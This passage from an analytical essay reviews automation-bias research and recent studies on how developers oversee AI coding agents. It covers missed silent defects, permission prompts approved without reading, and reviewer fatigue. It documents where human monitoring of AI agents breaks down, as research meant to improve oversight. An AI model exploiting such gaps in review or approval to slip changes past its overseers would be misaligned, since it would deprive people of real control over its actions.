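In a control room, an alarm often alerts the operator when something goes wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent defect" for an error in plausible code that passes the available checks, and the refund error is one. Tests are the closest thing software has to an alarm, but they catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for. If the agent writes both the function and its tests, and assumes the list price in both, the tests will pass because they contain the same error as the function.

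Older automation could also fail silently, as it did on the *Royal Majesty*, but a crew can measure a ship's actual position with a second instrument. The right refund, however, depends on what the company meant to promise, and asking someone may be the only way to find that out.

Prose gives even fewer signs of error than code does. Suppose the assistant also drafts the refund policy for the company's website and promises refunds within 60 days when the company offers 30. Nobody can run the policy to expose the mistake, as they might with code. One of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described being jolted into checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that did not exist. The error would have been harder to notice if the article had been real but had not supported the claim.

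Longer output also takes longer to check, whereas a pilot can read an altimeter at a glance however long the flight lasts. Review time can grow faster than the number of lines because functions affect one another. Three functions form 3 pairs that might interact, and 30 functions form 435. Most of those pairs will not matter, but the reviewer has to work out which ones do. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, conclude from earlier research that AI reduces the effort of writing code and increases the effort and the stakes of reviewing it.

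The levels describe who made a decision at the time, but not whether anyone can still explain it a year later. A landing is over when the aircraft stops, but the refund function may run for years, and someone will have to change it when the company introduces gift cards and explain it when an auditor asks. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes adjustable oversight for coding agents, 12 of 21 experienced users named the erosion of their own understanding of the codebase as a leading concern, and 13 named subtle bugs that pass review. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites evidence that in long iterative tasks, code written by agents loses its structure faster than code written by people.

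### When checking pays

Nobody can check everything, so a developer needs some way of deciding what to read. A simple rule is that checking pays when

probability of a defect × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of checking.

The table below applies the rule to two small changes and a large one. The numbers are invented and based on a cost of $100 per hour of the developer's time.

| Change | Probability of a defect | Chance of catching it | Loss avoided | Expected benefit | Cost of checking |
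|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the refund button | 2% | 90% | $100 | $1.80 | $5 (3 minutes) |
| One line that sets the refund amount | 2% | 90% | $20,000 | $360 | $5 (3 minutes) |
| Whole refund feature, 40 files | 30% | 50% | $20,000 | $3,000 | $600 (6 hours) |

The developer can reasonably merge the button change unread but should read the line that sets the amount, although the two changes are equally short and equally likely to be wrong. The large change is also worth reading, though perhaps not in full. Suppose one hour spent only on the files that handle money would catch the defect 45% of the time. That hour costs $100 and has an expected benefit of $2,700. The other five hours cost $500 and raise the chance of catching the defect by five percentage points, which is worth $300, so the developer should stop after the first hour.

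This gives a way to tell misuse from reasonable delegation without knowing the outcome. Merging the button unread is delegation and merging the refund amount unread is misuse, even if the button's colour turns out to be wrong and the amount right. A count of unread approvals can't separate the two. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that 61% of the developers who carefully review most or all generated code still often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. That may be sensible when the action runs the tests, but probably isn't when it deletes a database.

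People already do something like this calculation. The interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had, and their confidence in the AI, which grew with its past successes. Some skipped checks deliberately. Others realised only afterwards that they had not evaluated the output. They had skipped the check without weighing anything, even in cases where applying the rule would have led to the same choice.

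The rule is easy to misapply because undetected defects make the defect rate look lower than it is. Suppose 5 of a developer's last 50 changes contained a defect, but only 1 of those defects has been found. The developer sees a defect rate of 2% when the true rate is 10%, and so values checking at a fifth of what it is worth. Developers may also underestimate the loss when it falls on customers or the finance department rather than on themselves.

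If the developer knows nothing about billing and would find the defect only 2% of the time, six hours of reading costs $600 and saves an expected $120. But merging the change unread still carries an expected loss of $6,000. If the feature is worth less than that, the developer should find a reviewer who knows billing, release the feature to a few customers first, or leave it out.

The rule counts only defects, so it undervalues reading. Someone who has read the code can explain it better later, which gives a team that will have to answer for its refunds a reason to read more than the rule suggests.

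### The case against levels, and the replies

Levels were hard to fit to real systems before coding agents existed. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the US Defense Science Board advised the Defense Department to stop using them. Its task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and called them "counter-productive" because they drew attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. They also implied that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, when in practice it can be at several levels at once. The board wanted designers to state explicitly which functions belong to the person and which to the computer, and to let that division change between phases of a mission.

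Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) extended the board's criticism in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They argued that "autonomy" mixes up self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, with self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA let them, because the consequences of a failure would have been so serious. An agent that is allowed to merge its own billing changes but cannot discover the discount rule has the opposite problem, which Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust. They also objected that levels do not always form an order (completion and the chat edit are an example) and that they give designers too little guidance.

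David Kaber, who had helped develop a later version of the levels, opened a 2018 special issue of a human-factors journal by reviewing criticisms of them. One, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, was that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". This counts against the authority prediction in particular, which uses levels to predict who will answer for a result.

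In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) wanted to improve the levels rather than drop them, by describing in detail how people respond at each level, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, reported that Kaber also defended the levels as convenient and as the best that researchers can currently offer designers. They were unconvinced, because a convenient model that predicts badly is no help in designing a nuclear plant, and keeping it for lack of an alternative discourages people from looking for one. They noted that only 4 of the 18 experiments in a meta-analysis supporting the levels had any participants who were not students, and that those four gave little support for applying the results to complex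 work. They also cited several airlines that gave their pilots rigid definitions of levels but later dropped them. The airlines had concluded that the definitions assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist", because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features as they need them.

Defenders of the levels can answer part of this criticism. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley sets a level for each function separately and lets it change over time, which removes the assumption that a system has a single level. Wickens, replying to Kaber, argued that simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others would address some of the doubts about its use in design. More recently, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposed five levels and treated autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate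 from the agent's capability. This is consistent with much of Bradshaw and colleagues' point about two dimensions, but it keeps the levels for one of them. Sheridan was less hopeful than the other defenders, writing in a commentary quoted by EE World that a science of dividing functions between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective".

For coding assistants, the objections hold against rating a whole product or session with one number. They are much weaker against asking who selected a particular decision and who could have stopped it before it took effect. A manager learns more from "level 5 for the approach, level 8 for the refund amount" than from "a level 5 agent". Only experiments can settle the separate question of whether people also catch fewer failures at higher levels.

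### Requiring AI without time to review it

The checking rule assumes that the developer is free to spend the hour. Many employers influence that choice, so Parasuraman and Riley's category of abuse applies. Suppose a team merges 50 changes a week and spends an hour reviewing each. The employer then requires everyone to use a coding agent, and the team produces 100 changes a week. If the employer still allows 50 hours for review, each change gets 30 minutes, even if its policy requires careful reading.

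Even that is probably optimistic. Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which AI-generated contributions needed more rounds of review than human-written ones. Adding an AI reviewer may not make up the difference, because reviewers with AI assistance in another study they cite found more minor problems but no additional serious ones.

The requirement also changes the trade-off for the individual developer. An hour of reading costs the company $100. For a developer with a target of 20 merged changes a week, the same hour might mean missing the target, while someone else bears most of the loss from a wrong refund. It can therefore be rational for the developer to skip the check even when the company can expect to lose more than it saves.

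The military has made a similar mistake. The Defense Science Board found that the Pentagon had rushed unmanned systems into combat without enough training or support, so troops often first learned to use them in the field, and the services needed extra staff to work around the systems' limitations.

Requiring people to use AI is not abuse if the employer plans for its effect on reviewers, for example by measuring how long reviews take and adding reviewers or limiting the agent to changes where a mistake would do little harm. An employer who counts only merged changes would not notice that reviews had gotten worse until the refunds went wrong.

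## Experiments on automation before language models

In most of the experiments behind the five predictions, researchers put a person in a simulated cockpit or control room, gave them an automated helper, and made it fail at moments the researchers had chosen. They could therefore count how many failures each person caught.

### Steady automation and a second job

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and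 switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation caught far fewer failures than people with varying automation. But this difference appeared only when they had other work to do. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently with either kind of automation.

The result about workload fits the complacency prediction well. A developer who answers messages while an agent runs is in the first situation, and one who sits down only to review is closer to the second. The result about reliability fits less well, because the constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor, and consistency seems to have dulled their attention whether or not the automation was good. Under the prediction, a developer whose assistant fails on every tenth change would stay alert, but that assistant's reliability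 is constant too. A developer whose assistant does well one week and badly the next would be a better match for the alert group.

### Missing what the aid missed

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues wanted to know whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have noticed without one. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the map and gauges were always right.

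| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Said nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

These are averages per student. On the silent events, any response counted as noticing, even a wrong one. The 6.0 is the total minus the other scores, and it is unsurprising because students without the aid had no wrong instruction to follow.

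Researchers divide automation bias into omission errors, where people miss events that an automated aid doesn't report, and commission errors, where they follow its wrong instructions. Students with the aid made an average of 2.44 omission errors on the six events it didn't report, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also made an average of 3.92 commission errors out of a possible six, and 23% of these students followed every wrong instruction, although checking a gauge would have revealed the mistake each time.

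The aid still improved their total score by five events. On these figures, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five, assuming that people kept treating it the same way and that silences and wrong instructions were equally common. The calculation also weights every event equally, so the limit would be much lower where failures are as costly as wrong refunds.

Excessive trust doesn't easily explain the errors, because the students relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Opinions of the aid did matter somewhat, since students who believed it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them. Errors correlated most strongly with agreeing that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the task (0.66 for commission errors and 0.44 for omission errors). Diffusion of responsibility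 would produce this result. But the students filled in the questionnaire afterwards, and those who had stopped watching the gauges may have been describing what they had done.

### Whether a second person helps

Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, found that pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss what an automated aid missed and to follow its wrong instructions. This finding is relevant to companies that might add a second reviewer because they worry about unread code.

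In the NASA report, 48 of the 144 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, on the same tasks with the same kind of aid. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but only the pilot pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. On average, crews of either size missed 1.85 of the six silent events, or about 31%. If two people had monitored independently and each missed 31%, they would both have missed only about 10%.

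The experiment doesn't show whether the co-pilot left the gauges to the pilot or was busy multiplying. Either explanation is a concern for code review, where the second reviewer usually has their own work to finish and may assume that the first has read the code. We can infer little from this result about a reviewer with protected time and a specific job, such as checking every amount of money, because their situation would differ from the co-pilot's.

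Skitka and her colleagues tried three other remedies in the same experiment. They displayed the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid for half of the crews, and they told some crews during training that they must verify each instruction. Neither remedy made a difference. The third was training that explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Crews with that training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for crews with ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to flag.

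A standard banner on AI-written pull requests that tells reviewers to check carefully resembles the label that failed. The training result is more encouraging, but only for mistakes that the reviewer has some cue to question. A trained person can doubt an instruction on the screen, but has no such cue when a gauge triggers no alert or when nobody has flagged a refund function.

### Accountable for what?

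The accountability prediction was limited to people who expect to justify their accuracy, and the main support for that limit is another experiment from the same group. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as responding quickly, did not reduce errors in the same way. A team should therefore expect better checking if it holds developers answerable for correct refunds, but not if it holds them answerable only for closing tickets on time.

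A smaller experiment found a narrower benefit. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students picked out targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors unless they were accountable. Accountability therefore seems to have protected people from a bad aid, but this result doesn't show that it improves everyone's work.

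Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computerised displays, through simulated flights where they could make either kind of error. Making some of them accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data, and it doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

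The students and the pilots may have responded differently because pilots already answer for the safety of every flight, so an experimenter's reminder may add little, whereas a student in a laboratory normally answers to nobody. Experienced developers are probably somewhere in between. Their names are already in the change history, and a rule making them responsible for what they merge may add nothing new. A scheduled meeting where the finance department requires them to explain the refund amounts is closer to the condition that worked. None of these experiments tested such a meeting, though, and people who get used to it may come to treat it as a formality.

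### More automation, worse failures?

The trade-off prediction has the most experiments behind it and is the most sharply disputed. Its supporters call it the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base the prediction on their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Jamieson and Skraaning criticised for relying on students.

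The meta-analysis ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated the ranks with people's performance. The correlation could range from −1, if performance always fell with more automation, to 1, if it always rose. It averaged 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it failed. People with more automation also tended to be less aware of what was going on.

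Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown. More automation made performance worse in five, had no consistent effect in two, and was associated with better performance in the other two, though the improvement was tiny in one of them. The average of −0.34 is evidence of a real tendency toward worse performance, but a designer's system could easily be an exception.

The meta-analysis also found that the harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. By that standard, an assistant that explains how the billing module treats discounts is fairly safe, even if it does all the analysis, while one that chooses the refund amount is riskier. The finding gives some empirical support to the advice to automate analysis more freely than decisions.

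These experiments match work with coding assistants only loosely, however. In the meta-analysis, "failure" meant that the automation stopped completely and the operator had to do its job by hand. A developer would be in that position if the agent went offline halfway through a change. The refund error is different because the agent appears to have finished. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how well people take over than of whether they notice that they need to. None of them compared a system that had a higher level of automation with one that automated a later stage. Code completion and a chat edit differ in that way, so the meta-analysis can't be used to predict which should fail worse.

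*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) presented the strongest challenge to the lumberjack model. It tested the effect with expert nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant instead of one simplified task. As Wickens and colleagues describe the study, a computer guided the operators through test procedures on a pressure relief system, with three degrees of automation as well as a manual version. When a valve failed to close, operators with more automation handled it no worse. More automation also improved situation awareness on the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

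In their reply, Wickens and colleagues objected that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant failed while the computer that guided the operators kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, and good automation might well help people deal with a fault elsewhere. Similarly, an experiment in which developers use a working agent to investigate an outage at the card company can't show how they would respond on discovering that the agent had written the wrong refund amount.

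This objection is convincing, and it is enough to show that the study does not refute the trade-off. The reply's other points vary in strength. The study measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important, but a well-trained operator might know that without knowing their current values. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the two halves of the trade-off. With only eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, it may also have been too small to detect a difference. Operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, as the model predicts. Wickens and colleagues think the study should have given these ratings more weight, but people can feel out of the loop and still perform well.

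Wickens and colleagues nevertheless conceded that it is an open question whether the effect applies to complex real work. This matters a great deal for applying it to software development, which is also complex work done by trained people. The trade-off is still a reasonable expectation for coding agents, though the evidence is better for its first half than for its second.

Designers often hope to reduce the trade-off by showing people what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this helped with automation of individual components. They could not reproduce the benefit in a third experiment, where the automation carried out the steps of a procedure, and they advised caution about extending the principle to automation that behaves like an agent. A coding agent that prints each command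 as it works is transparent in roughly this sense, so printing the commands may help developers less than the agent's designers expect.

### Rejecting a better aid

People can also ignore automation that outperforms them. Dzindolet and colleagues produced both problems with almost the same task. Students saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and judged whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. A computer aid also gave its judgement.

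In one version, the aid answered before the student did. The students erred 27% of the time when the aid was wrong, which Dzindolet and colleagues called misuse, and 13% of the time when it was right, which they called disuse. They found misuse more likely than disuse whether the aid was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate.

That conclusion depends on how one counts errors. If the average rates also applied to the 90% accurate aid, then over 100 photographs the students would make 2.7 errors by accepting some of its 10 wrong answers and 11.7 by rejecting some of its 90 right ones. That is 14.4 errors in all, compared with 10 if they had copied the aid every time. Similarly, a study that reports only how often developers accept bad suggestions could overlook a larger number of good suggestions that they rejected.

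In the other version, the students had to commit to an answer before seeing the aid's. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's, earning a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among students who had just learned that the aid had far outperformed them, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar experiment, 67% did so although the aid had made half as many errors. When the students explained their choice in one of the experiments, 23% wrote that they did not trust the aid as much as themselves.

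The order therefore seems to matter a great deal. People relied on the automation's answer when it came first, but preferred their own if they already had one. Coding assistants nearly always answer first, so a developer may never form an independent view of the refund rule. Writing "refund the price paid" before reading the agent's code would give the developer something to compare it with, but it might also make them too attached to their own design.

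The experiments so far do not show that seeing errors causes disuse. In the coupon experiments, people were told how many mistakes the aid had made, but it had made fewer than they had. The early experiments on trust after failures, set in a simulated orange-juice plant, did not show it either. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003) reports better evidence from later experiments by Mary Dzindolet's group. People who watched an aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased reliance even when that reliance was unwarranted. Explaining why an assistant sometimes invents functions might similarly stop developers from abandoning it, but also make them too forgiving of its other mistakes.

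### Attention as the common cause

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and both result from how people allocate attention. A person with several tasks gives less attention to the one the automation is handling. If the automation then misses something or gives bad advice, the person may not take in the information that would have exposed the error. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice and instructions do not reliably prevent them.

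The account explains why people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. It also explains why the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, since a warning can make people examine the instruction in front of them without making them check everything else regularly. It would predict that a developer catches more defects after closing the chat window and the ticket queue than after reading a reminder to be careful.

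One result of Skitka's first experiment fits poorly with the simplest version of this account. If students had withdrawn attention from the gauges to concentrate on steering, their steering should have improved, but it didn't improve significantly, and they found the work just as difficult with the aid as without it. Perhaps they didn't put the spare attention to good use. Attention also explains why a person never looks at the gauge better than it explains why someone looks at it and believes the aid anyway. The second person needs a reason to look again, and reducing distractions would not provide one.

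The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment, uses "automation bias" to mean the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. This definition covers more than the errors these experiments counted, and it does not specify how much scrutiny is enough.

### When the right answer is on the screen

Skitka did not have to decide how much checking was enough, because the gauges were always right and took only a moment to read. A developer has no equally quick and reliable way to check the refund rule. The laboratory results could therefore be too optimistic, since people who neglect a one-second check are unlikely to be more willing to do a six-hour one. The results could also be too pessimistic, because the students had little at stake and could not improve the aid, whereas a developer can write a test that catches the same mistake next time.

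Open-ended work also makes it harder to say what counts as an error. Suppose a customer cancels halfway through a month. The agent's code could refund the whole month or only the unused half, and the company has never decided which. A developer who accepts the agent's choice has not contradicted any reliable instrument. Researchers could measure the agent's influence by giving the same task to developers without an agent and comparing their choices, but the comparison would not show that the influence was bad.

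Jamieson and Skraaning object more generally that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, because their behaviour emerges from interactions that nobody can fully predict. They therefore prefer to build design principles from observing complex work instead of deducing them from simple experiments. If they are right, adding more students and more gauges would not make the experiments comparable to work on a large codebase. Their argument probably goes too far for a single line that sets a refund amount, which a developer can check much as an operator checks a reading, but it is more persuasive for a forty-file change.

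The experiments are least informative about who can answer for a result. Even those on accountability measured errors, and a correct button press needs little explanation. A student who copied a correct answer from the aid would get the same score as one who read the gauge, but only the student who read the gauge could explain why the answer was right.

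## Controlled experiments with AI coding assistants

Programmers who check an agent's code have no gauge to read, so they have to work out for themselves what might be wrong and how to expose it. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users about when they stop checking, then ran an experiment to see how well programmers work this out.

The 36 participants all knew at least basic Python. Each had six short tasks of the kind a gym's booking system might need, such as totalling members' charges or removing duplicates from a waiting list. On every task, an agent wrote one function directly into the file. The researchers had arranged for the code to be correct on two of the tasks. On two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. On the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the less obvious requirements.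 Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before submitting their work, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Perry and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure.

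People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide, but only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. Sixteen participants fixed one of their silent defects and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough for the one they fixed. Finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough, so success may partly explain the higher rating. Still, a developer who admits to checking one change less carefully than usual gives a reviewer useful information.

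Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The longer time includes the repair, so this difference doesn't show that slowing down helps catch defects. Time also doesn't explain why participants did better on some tasks than others. They averaged 8.7 minutes on a task about overlapping class times, where only 1 of 12 fixed the defect, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where 9 of 12 fixed it.

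The billing defect resembles the refund case. The function should have subtracted refunds from a member's total, but ignored them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance. In the class-times task, the code merged two classes if one ended exactly when the next began, so only a test with two such classes would expose the defect. The overall figure of 39% is an average over six defects, and a different six could have given a very different number.

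Programmers with more Python skill fixed more of their silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company that assigns its billing code to whoever has the most practice with agents may therefore be selecting for the wrong skill, especially since the less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident.

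The experiment had no group that wrote the functions by hand, so it can't show whether people who use an agent ship more defects than people who don't. The tasks were also short and artificial, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the stakes felt low.

### Where the checking broke down

The participants who missed defects had not simply skipped checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 cases got:

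| Step | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all of these steps, which brings the total to 28.

By far the largest loss came between checking something and checking something relevant. In 23 cases people only did generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. One participant described copying the instructions to the agent and asking it to handle edge cases. An agent can find its own mistakes this way, but a person who doesn't know what it examined can't tell what it left out. Another participant noticed that the supplied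 example never tested whether the function ignored capital letters, and wrote a test for that requirement, which failed.

In five cases people produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. Parasuraman and Manzey's attention account does not easily explain this, because these people were looking for errors and had the wrong answer in front of them. They may not have had a clear idea of the right answer. A developer who runs the refund function on a discounted order gets a number whether or not the code is correct, and has to know what the customer paid to recognise a wrong one.

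A manager who judged oversight by activity would also have been misled. People who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. The pauses are consistent with reading and thinking, but could also include waiting. Typing speed, cursor distance, heart rate and breathing did not distinguish the two groups, and eye movements did not do so reliably.

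After their first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions were right. In the next three, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks (about 92% did in the first round and 91% in the second), but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases instead of 31%. This result is more encouraging than that of Skitka's experiment, where a "Verify" label made no difference. However, some of the improvement may have come from practice, which the experiment couldn't rule out because everyone saw their results. Participants could also tell from the results that the experiment contained hidden mistakes. One said that failing a task they had been sure of made them suspect "a trap". In the refund case, comparable feedback would take ten days to arrive and might never reach the person who merged the code.

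### After a visible mistake

Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that people can quickly become complacent after an assistant succeeds. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

This would be a very fast return to complacency, but the 9% comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Three more fixes would have raised it to 36%. Across all the silent defects, people fixed about the same share after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). If a visible failure makes programmers more careful, the effect seems to last about one task.

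This experiment also does not fully test the complacency prediction, because nobody worked with an agent that had a long record of success. The agent's code was wrong on four of every six tasks. That should have kept people alert, at least once they had seen their results, but they still missed about half of the silent defects in the second round.

Visible mistakes may also cause people to stop using an assistant, which is the disuse prediction. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 US adults, who were not selected as programmers, and an AI that drew diagrams. Participants watched it make ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after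 three and 21 cents after five.

Errors reduced use, but the lower bids are hard to call an overreaction. If the AI kept succeeding at the same rate, a chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one error, 35 cents after three and 25 cents after five. Between one error and five, its value fell by 20 cents and the bids fell by 6. People undervalued the most reliable version by far the most, so seeing many mistakes was not the main cause of disuse. Some may have expected to do worse than the demonstration because they had to write their own instructions for the AI.

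Anthis and colleagues had also expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more than errors on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, not a significant difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that glaring mistakes cause the most disuse. However, all the errors were obvious, so the experiment did not make the comparison the prediction depends on, between an assistant that fails visibly and one that fails silently.

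### Approving one command at a time

An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 tested how well people review permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

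The command was refused by 143 testers, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. The later decline does look like fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether the command's timing was randomized. If testers who click through prompts quickly were more likely to see it late, some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. The company also does not report how often testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 5% of all commands, catching 5% of dangerous ones would mean that they had stopped telling the two apart.

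The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not in their own codebases. A command that deletes a database would be a disaster for a developer who needs the database but would hardly affect a tester, so approving commands without reading them may have been a fairly sensible way to get through the session. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated might take extra care.

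Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why new sessions would stop asking users to approve each action. It therefore had a commercial interest in showing that people review prompts badly. The basic finding is still believable, because the sample is large and the low rate is consistent with decades of research on monitoring. The exact figure of 13.6% probably doesn't apply to developers protecting their own systems.

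The dangerous command was also easier to spot than a silent defect, because a tester could recognise it by reading one prompt, without knowing what a customer had paid. Many testers still missed it, which suggests that they weren't reading the prompts. Many of the programmers in the gym experiment, however, read the code, ran it and still did not find the problem. Fewer prompts might help the testers, but would do little for those programmers.

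### When a partner can see the prompts

The accountability prediction is that people check more when they expect to justify their accuracy. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) studied a mild form of accountability, the presence of another student. Twenty computer science students, in ten pairs who already knew each other, spent 17 minutes on a programming problem in each of three arrangements: alone with an AI assistant, with a partner while each had a private assistant, and with a partner and one shared assistant. The assistant mostly gave hints rather than full solutions.

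| | Alone with AI | Partner, private AI | Partner, shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code that the AI wrote | 23.1% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Felt responsibility to understand suggestions (out of 7) | 2.80 | 2.60 | 6.05 |
| AI suggestions used or discussed | 83% | 45% | 67% |
| Subtasks completed, out of three | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Students used far less AI-written code when they had a partner, and did not complete significantly fewer subtasks. The sizes of these effects are uncertain. For students working alone, the 95% confidence interval for the share of code written by AI runs from 4.4% to 66.5%, and one pair took 56% of its code from the AI while working together. One of them attributed this to habit.

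Daryanto and colleagues connect the drop to accountability, because several students said that they were more careful when a partner could see their prompts. But in the table, students with private assistants felt no more responsible than students working alone, yet they used as little AI code as those who shared an assistant. Felt responsibility can't be the main reason for the drop. A simpler explanation is that a partner is another source of ideas. Students spoke about four times as often in pairs as alone, and someone talking through a solution with a partner has less need for the assistant's code.

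The students also may not have been accountable for the right thing. One of them did not want to be "looked down upon by being reliant on AI". That worry is a reason to use less AI code or to hide using it, but not necessarily to test it. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment on accountability, it mattered what participants were accountable for.

The experiment measured how much AI output students accepted, not whether they found its mistakes, so it did not test the accountability prediction. It does suggest that visibility affects how responsible people feel. A colleague who reviews a pull request usually sees the finished code but not the conversation that produced it, which is closer to the private arrangement than to the shared one. Teams could attach the agent's session to the pull request, but a developer might react differently to a colleague who reads the prompts a day later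 than to a friend who is watching. The effect may also wear off, since students felt less responsible and used more AI-written code on later tasks within a 90-minute session.

### Feeling that the code is one's own

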